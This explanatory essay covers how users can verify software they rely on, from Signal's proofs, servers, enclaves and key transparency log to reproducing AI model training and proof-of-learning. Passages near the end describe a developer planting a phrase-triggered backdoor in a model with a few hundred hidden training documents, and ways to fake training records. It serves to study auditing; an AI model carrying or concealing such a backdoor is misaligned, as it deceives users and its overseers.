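Libcrux implements ML-KEM, a standard quantum-resistant way of agreeing on a key, and Cryspen extended that implementation for use in SPQR at Signal's request. On 5 February, the security firm Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and two related libraries. The maintainers, whom the firm calls CE Labs, replied a week later that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software then examined the verified code and reported three errors in it in *We Found Bugs in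 CE Labs’ Verified Code*.

The first was in the specification of a step that expands a small number *x* into a larger one. The standard multiplies *x* by 3329, divides by 2ᵈ, where *d* is the number of bits in *x*, and rounds to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor before dividing and then drop the remainder:

(3329·*x* + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ

The specification always added 1664, about half of 3329. That is the right amount for the opposite step, which divides by 3329, and someone had apparently copied it from there. For *d* = 1 and *x* = 0, the specification gave 1664 / 2 = 832 instead of the correct answer, 0.

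The second error was in the specification of encryption, which omitted a conversion and so added two numbers in incompatible formats. The third was in a proof, where a supporting claim stated that values up to 4095 would fit in a single bit.

In the first two cases the program was right and the specification was wrong, while the third error was in a proof. None of the errors exposed anyone's messages. A full check would have revealed them, but the project's default settings accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. Symbolic Software found that the documentation still listed one of the affected parts as fully verified.

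In their reply, written before Symbolic Software reported these errors, the maintainers said that one of the original vulnerabilities was in a fallback for particular processors and another was in an unverified wrapper around verified code. They are right that a proof can't prevent mistakes in code it doesn't cover, but users also run that code. Symbolic Software objects that the reply ignored the most serious flaws. One was a counter that could return to zero and reuse a number that must never repeat, which can let an attacker read or forge messages. By the firm's account, the maintainers also blocked it on GitHub and accused it of bad faith, then adopted its fixes.

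A mistake shared by the program and the specification would have been worse, because even a full check would have passed. Lean can't protect against that either. For the DeepMind proofs, the protection is that people reviewed the specifications and that the code failed the check when the two bugs were restored. The proofs also assume that the underlying encryption methods are correct, so they don't show whether an implementation of ML-KEM is correct.

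### Do enough readers find the flaws?

Most software has no proofs, and its users rely on other people having read it. Two well-known cases suggest that code often has too few readers for the programmer Eric Raymond's optimistic slogan from the 1990s to apply: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

The first is Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts much of the world's web traffic. At the end of 2011 the project accepted a feature called a heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short piece of data and states its length, and the second sends the data back. But the code never checked the stated length against the actual length. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever lay next to that byte in the server's memory, including passwords and sometimes the server's secret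 key.

One of OpenSSL's developers had reviewed the feature and missed the problem. The faulty lines then stayed in public view for over two years, while about half a million secure websites came to run them. In spring 2014, Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found the bug independently of each other. Their employers paid them to do this kind of work, while OpenSSL had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations.

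Heartbleed was an honest mistake, but Jia Tan, who planted the 2024 backdoor in xz, was trying to mislead people reading the code. Jia Tan disguised the malicious machine code as compressed test files and put them in the public repository. A compression library needs such files, including some that are deliberately damaged, and nobody can tell what they contain by reading them.

Only the release archives contained the script that Jia Tan used to unpack the hidden code and build it into the library. Linux distributions such as Debian built their packages from these archives. Release archives often contain automatically generated scripts that the repository lacks, so an extra one did not look suspicious.

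But Jia Tan also left a clue in the public repository. A change made in February 2024 contained a stray full stop that made a test fail every time, which quietly disabled a security feature in some builds. Nobody is known to have objected until after the backdoor was discovered.

Freund found the backdoor while measuring the speed of a database, not while reviewing xz. He noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz, where he could inspect both the repository and the archive. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora but hardly any systems in everyday use. Public code did not lead Freund to the problem, but it made the cause much easier for him to find and for others to confirm.

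Signal's encryption has had far more expert attention than OpenSSL's heartbeat or the scripts in xz, but the rest of Signal's code has had less attention than its encryption. In October 2026, *Signal Vulnerability Lets Malicious Callers Block Hang-Ups* (Arghire, 2026) reported a flaw in RingRTC, the public library that Signal uses for calls. A malicious caller could stop a call from ending, which left the other person's audio and video on. Proofs about message encryption would not have revealed this flaw, because it was in how the software ended a call.

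## Why can't users check Signal's server, and what takes the place of that check?

Users can't check Signal's server the way they can check its Android app, because they can only send requests to the server. They rely on Signal to tell them what software the server runs.

In late April 2020, Signal stopped updating the public copy of its server code, though it kept running and changing the service. Users complained on GitHub, Reddit and Signal's own forum. The news site Android Police reported that Signal did not answer a GitHub complaint from 13 March 2021 or a request for comment from the German publication Golem. The site's writer saw no danger to the messages, since the apps still encrypted them, but nobody could run an up-to-date server or build a rival service on the code. Signal's website still carried a quote from Twitter's chief executive praising Signal as open source and peer-reviewed.

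In early April 2021, Signal published hundreds of changes at once, and the public server code jumped from version 3.21 to version 5.48. Signal was announcing a payments feature at the time, so it looked as if the company had held back the code to keep the feature secret. Marlinspike, then chief executive, apologised but denied this (XDA Developers, 2021). He said that Signal often publishes a feature's code only when it releases the feature, and that several overlapping releases had left no good moment to do so. He also said that spam had increased sharply and Signal did not want to show spammers its countermeasures straight away. He added that the company was under no gag order and that there was no "malware" it could install on the server, because the whole system was designed not to trust the server.

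His explanation is plausible, but outsiders could not check it. They noticed the gap only because the dates on a web page stopped changing. If Signal had kept posting small, harmless updates while running quite different code on its server, the apps would have worked just as well and nobody would have complained.

### The part Signal keeps private

One part of the server, the spam-detection system, is now permanently missing from the public code. Signal announced in November 2021 that it would develop this system in private (jimio, 2021, *Improving first impressions on Signal*). Cryptographers design encryption protocols to stay secure even if attackers know how they work, but spammers who could read a spam filter's rules would adjust to them.

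The filter has little information to use because the server can't read messages. When a user reports spam, the app sends the server only the sender's phone number and a one-time ID for the message. If many people report an account, or if it seems automated, the server can make the sender solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be hard for computers) before sending more. jimio promised that Signal would keep the private part of the code as small as possible and publish the interfaces between it and the rest of the server.

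This is a good reason for secrecy, but it requires users to trust Signal. The filter runs on the server, so it could record whatever information the server has about who is active and when, and users can't check that it doesn't. Even an auditor with full access to Signal's machines could not match everything on them to public source code.

### Would up-to-date code settle the matter?

Even if Signal published all its server code on the day it went live, users would know only what the server was supposed to run. They could request the hash of the program it was actually running, but an altered server could send back the hash of the published program instead. Testing the server's behaviour wouldn't help much either, because a server that delivers every message and also keeps a secret list of the recipients looks the same from outside as one that only delivers messages.

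Signal acknowledged in *Technology preview* (moxie0, 2017), a post about how the app finds a user's contacts, that "we could surreptitiously modify the service" to log users' requests. Someone who hacked the service could do the same, or a government agency could order Signal to do it.

### Making the server matter less

Signal's main substitute for checking the server is an app designed so that a dishonest server has little to reveal. In *Technology Preview for secure value recovery*, jlund (2019) writes that Signal wants a system in which users don't have to trust the company with their data.

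For messages, end-to-end encryption takes the place of checking the server. The phone generates the user's secret key and never sends it to Signal, so someone who rewrites the server's software still doesn't have it. A user concerned about message contents therefore has to check the app, which is possible on Android, but can largely ignore what the server is running. Signal encrypts group details, profile names and photos in the same way.

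The server also needs each message's destination, but not its sender. In 2018 Signal introduced "sealed sender", which removes the sender's identity from the outside of the message. That information had helped prevent forgery and abuse, and Signal's *Technology preview* of the feature describes what replaced it. Each phone regularly fetches a short-lived certificate containing its owner's phone number and public key, and puts it inside the encrypted message, where only the recipient can read and check it. To limit abuse, the sender must also prove knowledge of a 96-bit token that the recipient's phone derives from its profile key.

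### What Signal has handed over

Signal's replies to governments are the best public evidence of how little it stores. Its *Government Requests* page lists eight published cases between 2016 and November 2026. In October 2021, a grand jury in California asked for names, addresses, correspondence, contacts, groups and calls. Signal (2021) replied with the time each account was created and the date it last connected.

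Investigators have since started asking for less. A subpoena that Signal (2026) published in March requested only the creation and last connection times for 37 phone numbers. Seven of the numbers had no account. For another 24, Signal had nothing from the period the subpoena covered, presumably because neither date fell within it. Signal supplied data on the remaining six.

In October 2026, prosecutors in Washington, DC asked Signal for "all customer or subscriber account information" on four phone numbers. Only one number had an account, according to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats*. Signal gave the date and time that account was created and the date it last connected, but not the time of the last connection, because Signal doesn't keep it.

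These replies have been consistent for ten years, and a company that hid records from a grand jury would take a serious legal risk. But they describe only what Signal had stored at the time of each request, and a server could start recording more the next day. The public list may also be out of date, because a court can order Signal to keep a request secret. The subpoena published in March 2026 came with an order banning Signal from mentioning it for a year, until lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union got the order changed.

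### What could a dishonest server still do?

A server can refuse to deliver messages, and it can see when each phone connects. It can also work out who is talking to whom, despite sealed sender. Martiny, Kaptchuk and colleagues showed in *Improving Signal's Sealed Sender* that the sender's anonymity breaks down once two people exchange several messages.

The server still sees who receives each message, and the timing of replies can reveal who is talking to whom. If Alice writes to Bob and Bob answers, a delivery to Bob is soon followed by one to Alice. One such coincidence is weak evidence, because many other people receive a message in the same few seconds. Suppose 1% (an invented figure) of Signal's 70 million users do. After three exchanges, about 70,000,000 × 0.01³ = 70 unrelated people will have received a message at the right moment every time. After five, the expected number is 0.007,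 which leaves only Alice. Real users are less independent, since many are active at the same times of day, but more exchanges can make up for that. Brigham and Hopper (2023), in *Poster*, extended the attack from pairs to groups.

A dishonest server could even forge messages until recently. Truong, Terzo and Paterson (2026), in *Message Injection Attacks Against Signal*, described two ways of doing so, both of which relied on mistakes in the apps:

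- When Signal introduced identities based on usernames in 2022, the Android and desktop apps mishandled the link between these and phone numbers. Under certain conditions, the server could insert messages into a one-to-one chat. The app warned the user that the contact's key code had changed, but anyone who then compared the codes would have found them correct.
- The Android app left out some checks on sealed-sender messages. The server could insert messages into any chat, including group chats, at any time and without the users being able to notice.

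The second flaw had probably existed since 2018, so malicious server software could already have forged messages from an Android user's friends when Marlinspike wrote in 2021 that there was no malware Signal could install on its server. Signal fixed the first flaw two days after the researchers reported it and the second after eight days. The iPhone app had neither flaw, according to the timeline quoted in *[Patched] Message injection attacks against Signal*, a forum thread about the paper.

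The weak point of Signal's approach is that users can ignore the server only because the app checks everything, so one missing check can make the server dangerous again. The mistakes were at least in code that outsiders can read. Google DeepMind's proofs of November 2026 would not have ruled out the second flaw, because they don't cover sealed sender.

### How an app can check a program on a distant server

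Encryption solves the problem for messages because the server only has to pass them on, but some jobs require the server to work with the data itself. For example, when somebody installs Signal, the app has to check which of their phone contacts also use it, and Signal doesn't want to learn who they are.

The app used to send a hash of each phone number instead of the number. This gave little protection, because there are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, and a computer can hash them all in well under an hour and match each hash to its number. Users had to trust that the server was running the published code, which deleted the hashes after use.

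Since then, Signal has moved this lookup into an enclave, a protected area that some processors provide. The server's operator can start a program in the enclave but is not supposed to be able to see into it or change it while it runs. Signal uses Intel's SGX, which encrypts the program's memory with keys that never leave the processor. moxie0 explained that many of the SGX designers' early examples involved copy protection. For instance, a film company could check that a customer's computer was running an approved player before sending it a film. With Signal, the customer's phone checks the company's computer instead.

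The check is called remote attestation, and for contact discovery it works like this:

1. Signal publishes the source code of the lookup program, which builds reproducibly. Anyone can build it and calculate the hash that an enclave running it should have. The app contains this expected value.
2. Signal's server loads the program into an enclave. As it does so, the processor itself takes a hash of the program and its starting state. This hash is the measurement.
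3. The processor produces a statement that includes the measurement. Software from Intel, running in an enclave of its own, signs the statement with a key that the server's operator does not have.
4. The app checks that the signature traces back to Intel and compares the measurement with the expected value. If they differ, it does not send the contacts.
5. If they match, the app sends the contacts over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The program looks them up, encrypts the answer and sends it back.

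The signature in the third step makes this better than asking a server for its own hash. An altered server can repeat the honest program's hash, but it can't get the hardware to sign that hash for a different program. The app also has to confirm that the encrypted connection ends in the enclave that the statement describes. Otherwise the operator could send it a genuine enclave's statement and then read the contacts on another machine.

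The documentation for auditee, a tool for checking enclaves, describes the older version of the scheme, in which Intel ran an online service that verified these signatures and signed the result. Anyone could then use Intel's public key to check Intel's signature.

Attestation shows only that the running program has a particular hash. A reproducible build connects that hash to source code people can read, as Trail of Bits' *Enhancing trust for SGX enclaves* (2024) explains. Together, attestation and a reproducible build support two of the four claims, that the shipped program came from the published code and that the running program is the shipped one. Signal combines the two only for a few jobs, such as contact discovery and protecting recovery keys, not for the server as a whole.

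### What the operator can see from outside

Even with encrypted memory, the operator can see which parts of the memory a program reads, and this can be enough to reveal a phone number. *Technology Deep Dive* (gconnell, 2022) gives the example of a program that searches a sorted list of a billion numbers. The program reads the middle entry, then the one halfway through the upper or lower half, and keeps halving the list until it finds the number after about 30 steps. The operator can't read the entries but knows how the list is sorted, so the place where the search ends reveals the number.

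At first, Signal solved this by having the program read the entire list every time, handling many users' requests together to save work. This made the pattern of reads always the same, but it took a billion reads. In 2022 Signal switched to Path ORAM, a method that moves an entry to a new random place each time the program uses it, so somebody who watches two searches for the same number sees two different patterns. The entries sit in a branching structure about 30 levels deep. To use one, the program reads a whole path through the structure and writes it back, which takes 30 reads and 30 writes. A 30-step search therefore takes 30 × (30 + 30) = 1,800 operations instead of a billion, not counting some extra work to rearrange the entries.

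### What the user still has to trust

Users who rely on this check must trust the app that makes the comparison, the tools that built the enclave program, and Intel, which designs the processor and vouches for the keys. The hardware must also withstand attack by people with physical access to it, and researchers have broken into enclaves before.

The program inside the enclave can also have bugs. In 2026 a researcher at the security company V12 found two serious ones in Signal's contact discovery program, as CyberInsider reported. In the first, the enclave let the server start two workers on the same part of the database. A malicious operator could time them to make the program reveal the contents of its memory. In the second, the program checked that an object was valid before marking it as in use. An operator who paused the program between the two steps could swap in a different object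 and run code inside the enclave.

The researcher used each bug to extract the enclave's secret key, on hardware similar to what Signal rents from Microsoft. With that key, an operator could have pretended to be the enclave and read users' contacts. Attestation would not have revealed the attack, because the measurement describes the program as the processor loaded it, and the program with the bugs was the one Signal had published. Signal has since fixed both bugs.

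### A shared record of everyone's keys

The server also hands out public keys. If it gives Bob a false key for Alice, whoever holds the matching secret key can read his message, re-encrypt it with Alice's real key and pass it on without either of them noticing. Until recently, their only defence was to compare key codes, which Signal calls safety numbers.

In August 2026, Signal announced an automatic alternative, a transparency log that records which public key belongs to which phone number or username. Yen (2026), in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, compares it to a public ledger at a post office, where a clerk records each change of address on a new page in permanent ink and anyone can look up their own address or a friend's. Signal's log contains only scrambled versions of the phone numbers and usernames, so its auditors can't read them.

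The log is too large for phones to download, so Signal's server stores it in a Merkle tree. The server hashes every entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash is left, called the head. Changing any entry changes the head. To prove that an entry belongs under a given head, the server only has to send the hashes that the entry is combined with on the way to the head, which is about 30 hashes for a billion entries.

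Three auditors check the log, run by Signal, the large internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, and the security firm Trail of Bits. Hess (2026), in *How Trail of Bits helps verify the integrity of your Signal chats*, says that Trail of Bits wrote its auditor from scratch and that nobody pays the firm to run it. Each auditor checks that new entries only add to the log, periodically signs the head, and commits to signing only one version of the log's history.

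Suppose somebody in control of Signal's server wants to give Bob a false key for Alice. One way is to put it in the log. The auditors would sign it, because they can't tell a false key from the one Alice would get if she bought a new phone. But Alice's app regularly looks up her entry, and it would find a key that doesn't belong to any of her devices. It checks the same places in the log that Bob's app searches, so the server can't hide the false key where only Bob's app will look.

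The other way is to show Alice and Bob different logs:

1. On Monday, all three auditors sign the head of the real log.
2. On Tuesday, the server makes a copy, adds a false key for Alice and shows this copy only to Bob. Alice still sees the real log, so her app finds nothing wrong.
3. Bob's app accepts the copy. It contains everything the auditors signed on Monday and a few newer entries, just as an honest log would a day later.
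4. During the week, the auditors sign newer heads of the real log. They won't sign the copy, because it contradicts the history they have already signed.
5. By the following Monday, the latest signatures that fit Bob's copy are a week old. Bob's app requires signatures from all three auditors from the last seven days, so the check fails and the app shows a warning.

The server can therefore keep up the deception for at most about a week. It could try to avoid detection by giving Bob the real log again, but if Bob then looks up Alice, he will find a different key from the one he had. To continue for longer, an attacker would need all three auditors to sign both versions of the log, or would have to steal their signing keys. Signal's own auditor adds little protection against Signal, so protection depends mainly on the two outside firms.

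An attacker can read a lot of messages in a week, so the log works mostly by making attackers likely to be caught. It also has gaps. Alice's app checks her key automatically, but Bob has to open her safety number screen and tap a button to check it. He can do this only if his phone has Alice's number, which rules out many people who connected through usernames. If an attacker takes over Alice's whole account, the log will correctly show the attacker's key as the current one.

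The warning is also easy to misread. According to Hess, the app tells the user that automatic verification "is currently unavailable for your device". Signal's help page *What is Automatic Key Verification?* names a changed phone number and a wrongly set clock among the harmless reasons why the check may be unavailable, and says a missing status doesn't mean somebody has compromised the chat. That will nearly always be true, but if the server had given a user a false key, that user would read the same advice. The page recommends comparing safety numbers instead, the check that 21 of the 28 participants in the 2016 study got wrong.

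## Can an AI model be rebuilt from its published ingredients?

Anyone can check Signal's Android app by building it from the public code and comparing the result with the official file. An AI developer could in principle offer the same check by publishing a model's training data and training code. Other people could then retrain the model and see whether their weights had the same hash as the official ones. The data and training code correspond to the app's source code, training to compilation, and the weights to the compiled app.

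People can't read a file of several hundred billion numbers, so they have good reason to ask what went into it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) argues that copyleft licences like Signal's always depended on the technical fact that the published source produces the program people run.

For AI models, the link between source and program is weak. Besides the code and data, Hatta lists the training settings, the random numbers the computers drew, the software tools and the type of chip among the things that determine the weights. A programmer changes an app by editing the source and compiling it again, but most people who adapt a model train the finished weights a little further. The weights can therefore serve as source code for someone who wants to change the model, but they are not enough to show where it came from.

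### What developers publish

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) sorts today's models into closed, open-weight and open-source. Many people call the last group "fully open" because companies often use "open source" for models that come with weights and little else.

| | Closed (Claude, GPT, Gemini) | Open-weight (Qwen, DeepSeek, Inkling) | Fully open (Olmo, Apertus) |
|---|---|---|---|
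| Final weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training code | No | Sometimes in part | Yes |
| Training data | No | Usually only a description | Yes, or code for assembling it |
| Weights saved during training | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Could an outsider train it again? | No | No | A similar model, at a high cost |

Open-weight models can be very large. Inkling, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, has 975 billion weights (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026). Fully open models are usually much smaller. The newest from Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in the United States, is a family of five with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights each. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) offers the training data, the code and 1,707 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released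 version 1.5 of their model Apertus in July. ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) describe it as fully open and let companies use it commercially.

Some releases fall between the groups. The European consortium OpenEuroLLM published its model Prelude 9B on 2 December 2026 with weights, checkpoints, code, logs and the data for the main phase of training. According to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026), the consortium was still preparing the data for the final phase. Until it releases that data, outsiders can study most of the training but can't repeat all of it.

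### Does "open source" require the data?

The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI on 28 October 2024. It requires developers to release the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, but not the training data. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) explains that developers only have to give enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system".

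A late draft of *The Open Source AI Definition*, from the Open Source Initiative, spelled out what this information must include. Developers have to describe all the data, including any they can't share, and say where it came from and how they selected, labelled and cleaned it. They also have to list the data that is publicly available or that others could get from third parties, even for a fee.

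The Open Source Initiative had practical reasons for this rule. Its *Explaining the concept of Data information* cites privacy law, copyright and other rights that can make sharing a dataset illegal. A hospital that trains a model on patients' records, for example, can't publish those records. The initiative also feared that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data.

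Critics reply that a similar dataset is still different from the original. Hatta reports that the Software Freedom Conservancy, which defends free-software licences, objects that the definition doesn't make the process of building the system reproducible. Some Debian developers go further and say that Debian's rules would exclude most models that meet the definition, because nobody may redistribute the models' training data.

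The initiative's rule is a sensible compromise for people who want to build on a model, but it does little for those who want to verify one. Suppose a developer secretly adds a few hundred documents that train a model to misbehave when a prompt contains a certain phrase. A skilled person could follow the published description and get a substantially equivalent model without the hidden behaviour. The two models would score about the same on ordinary tests, and their weights would differ even without the added documents, so comparing the models wouldn't reveal the addition.

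The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition 1.0* says that it does not require full reproducibility but does enable it. It enables reproduction only if other people can get the data. The highest class in the Linux Foundation's competing framework requires more, including the raw datasets, checkpoints and logs. But Hatta points out that even a developer who releases all 17 components on the framework's list can't guarantee that a user will get the same weights.

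### Who could use the ingredients?

*Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2024), co-written by Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, argues that many people misapply ideas from free software to AI. The paper accepts that openness may let outsiders examine a model, reuse it and build on it. But training a competitive model from scratch takes enormous computing power and a lot of data and human labour, and publishing a model doesn't change who owns the data centres. A 2023 version of the paper, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), describes the costly resources behind AI as "pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies".

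This is consistent with Whittaker's job at an organisation that promotes its open code. A volunteer can check Signal by rebuilding its app from the published code on an ordinary computer. Rebuilding a large AI model from its published recipe takes a data centre, so the recipe gives the same volunteer very little power to check the developer.

Ai2, which develops fully open models, says that outsiders have used its open materials to find problems that would have stayed hidden in a closed system. In September 2026 it described how the company Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour in a model to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes. Goodfire needed the training data for this, but it didn't have to repeat the full training run.

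The machine-learning researcher Ben Recht argues in *The World Is Something We Make* (2026) that the concentration is not inevitable. He credits decades of progress in the field to researchers who shared their code, data and tests, and regards the turn to closed development as a choice that people can reverse. One of Olmo's developers writes in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that fully open models have to compete on performance, not just copy what others released 6 to 12 months earlier.

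So far, models developed in public are behind. The Marin project released one, Snowball, in October 2026, and Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, puts it nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Feuer also says that very little high-quality data is publicly available for reinforcement learning (a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards), and that other young labs buy this data from brokers.

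These projects show that people outside the largest companies can train useful models in the open. They don't refute Widder, Whittaker and West, because somebody still has to provide the computers. A nonprofit funds Marin, and Apertus runs on a national supercomputer.

### Why a second training run gives different weights

Even a fully open model is expensive to rebuild. Developers train models on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. Ai2 needed about a day on eight GPUs (8 GPU-days) for the main training stage of its smallest Olmicro model, and about a week on 128 GPUs (896 GPU-days) for its largest. Data Phoenix's *Ai2's OLMo 3.1* reported that Ai2 extended a single stage of training for Olmo 3.1 Think, a model with 32 billion weights, by 21 days on 224 GPUs. Repeating just that extension would take 4,704 GPU-days, or about $226,000 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU per hour, and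 training a leading commercial model takes far more.

The data can also change after training. The Apertus team removed personal data and text from websites that had opted out of AI training. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the team applied the opt-outs retroactively, so they also covered text collected before the owner objected. If more owners object later, anyone who reassembles the data and respects their wishes will get a different dataset.

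Suppose somebody has the money and exactly the same data. The weights will probably still differ, because computers round numbers. The usual format for numbers with fractions is called floating point, and its single-precision version keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Around 100,000,000 that is only enough to store every eighth whole number. Take the sum of 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1. If the computer adds the first two numbers first, it gets the right answer:

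(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

If it starts with the last two, it first has to store −99,999,999. The nearest numbers it can store are −100,000,000 and −99,999,992, so it rounds to −100,000,000, and the 1 disappears:

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

Training consists largely of long sums. A GPU splits each sum into pieces, adds up the pieces at the same time and then combines the results. Different GPUs split the sums differently, which can change how the results are rounded. The differences are usually tiny, but every training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a difference in the last digit spreads over tens of thousands of steps.

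Donaghy and colleagues describe several other causes. Some chips round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, but Nvidia's normally don't. Different chips also produce different random numbers from the same starting value, and ordinary software may reorder the data if the number of GPUs changes.

People therefore disagree about whether fully open models are reproducible. *Apertus*, an announcement on the Open Source Initiative's forum, promises "full reproducibility of the training process". Donaghy and colleagues name Apertus and Olmo among the models that nobody can fully reproduce. Both claims can be right, since a researcher who follows the Apertus recipe should get a model that behaves much the same, but not one with the same hash. Similar behavior is usually enough for research, but an auditor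 needs a matching hash to detect a small hidden change.

### Getting the same answer twice

Engineers first made progress with inference, which is a simpler computation than training. Models often give different answers to the same question even when the operator sets them to always choose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) showed that a GPU repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result every time. The popular explanation that answers vary because GPUs finish their parallel work in an unpredictable order is therefore mostly wrong.

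The main cause is that a server answers requests from several customers together in a batch. The number of requests changes the size of the batch, which affects how the software splits up its sums. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) highlighted this finding and quoted the lab's remark that servers without GPUs have the same problem.

The lab asked a model with 235 billion weights the same question 1,000 times. According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, it got 80 different answers. The blog post *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable* notes that all of them began with the same 102 tokens before starting to diverge. After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 answers were identical.

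This made the model slower. Hatta puts the slowdown at about 62% for the lab's version and 34% for a later version in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains how SGLang's developers built on the lab's work.

Researchers have since extended the result to different hardware. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a way to get identical results no matter how many GPUs a model is split across. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPUs, but only for one type of calculation within the model.

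An auditor may not need special software if the operator discloses enough. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that unmodified programs reproduced their results exactly when the researchers fixed the GPU type, the software versions, the number format and how the model was split across GPUs. Some models with weights rounded to whole numbers were exceptions.

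### A training run that anyone can replay

Until recently, repeating a model's training exactly mostly required the same type of machine. Hatta mentions a team that exactly repeated the training of six open-source models and one commercial model by recording the random choices and replacing calculations whose results could vary. But PyTorch, the most popular software for training models, generally can't guarantee identical results on two different kinds of chip.

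In September 2026 the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights whose training people can check on their own hardware. Gensyn runs a market in which strangers rent out computers for AI work, so it has a commercial interest in detecting cheats. To make this checking possible, Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum and set one rounding rule for all chips. They made every chip treat extremely small numbers as zero, because Apple's GPUs already do. Each random number depends only on a starting value and its position in the sequence, and the order of the data doesn't depend on how many machines take part.

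Gensyn published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 training steps and a hash of the weights for every step. An auditor starts from a checkpoint and uses a single machine to process, one at a time, the portions of data that Gensyn's 48 GPUs processed in parallel. The auditor's program adds up the results in the original order, updates the weights and compares their hash with the published one.

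Donaghy and colleagues estimate that reproducible training takes about five times as long as ordinary training. On the same 48 GPUs, PyTorch processed 1,136,000 tokens a second and Gensyn's software about 217,000. Calculating a hash after every step reduced this to about 169,000, making the total slowdown nearly sevenfold, though the researchers expect to remove most of the delay that hashing adds. The run took 27.8 days, compared with about four at PyTorch's speed. Because of the slowdown, they trained Open-1B on a tenth of the text that Ai2 had used for an older Olmo model of similar size, and Open-1B does worse than that model on most of the same tests.

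The whole run used 48 × 27.8 ≈ 1,334 GPU-days, so a volunteer with one GPU of the same kind would need more than three and a half years to check it. A thousand such volunteers could share the work and finish in less than two days, but most home computers are much slower. The volunteers would also have to check nearly every step, because a developer can add a backdoor with only a few pieces of data. If they replayed a random 1% of the steps, they would have only a 1% chance of including any particular step.

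The check also depends on software that the auditors must trust. They all use Gensyn's library of reproducible calculations, which the company describes as proprietary. None of them would detect a trick hidden in the library, like the one in Ken Thompson's compiler. An independent team could guard against this by writing a second library that follows the same rounding rules.

If the hashes match, auditors have very strong evidence that Gensyn made the weights from the published data, but they still don't know whether the data is harmless. Gensyn drew on a collection of 332 million documents, which would take a person over 600 years to read at one per minute without a break. An attacker who can't add secret documents could try to hide harmful ones in this public collection, much as Jia Tan hid malicious code in xz's public test files.

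Open-1B is also only a base model, which predicts text but has not had the further training that makes a chatbot helpful. Much of that training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from answers it has written itself. Developers often use one program to generate the answers and another to update the weights, and the two round numbers differently. The 2025 work on identical results across different numbers of GPUs was partly meant to make these programs produce the same results, and an auditor would also need them to do so to replay this stage.

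### Checking without repeating the whole run

Researchers have looked for checks that take less computation than full retraining since at least 2021, when Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed "proof-of-learning" as a way for a developer to prove that it had trained a model itself and not stolen it. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records which data it used between them. A verifier then repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and compares the results with the saved weights, allowing for small differences caused by rounding.

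The method assumes that faking such a record takes at least as much computation as honest training, but other researchers soon showed that it can take much less. In 2022 Rui Zhang and colleagues started from a finished model, invented a series of checkpoints leading up to it and altered the data slightly, so that each segment appeared to produce the next checkpoint within the permitted error. Jia and the other inventors of the method published further attacks with Congyu Fang in 2023. One exploited the fact that the verifier repeats only the segments with the largest changes, so an attacker could do those honestly and fake the rest.

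If a verifier accepts any result within a tolerance, two different sets of data can both pass as the origin of the same weights. A stricter tolerance would reject some honest developers whose hardware rounds differently.

Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud addressed some of these weaknesses in 2023 with "proof-of-training-data". Their verifier also receives the data, the code and the checkpoints, but runs additional tests. One test relies on a model being unusually good at predicting text it has just seen in training. If a developer claims to have used certain documents between two checkpoints, the later checkpoint should predict them better than similar documents that the developer left out. The developer must also commit to its random numbers in advance, so it can't keep trying new ones until it gets a result it wants.

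These tests caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. They work best against large lies, such as leaving out a substantial part of the data. Donaghy and colleagues object that both methods give only probable answers and could miss a backdoor created with a few documents.

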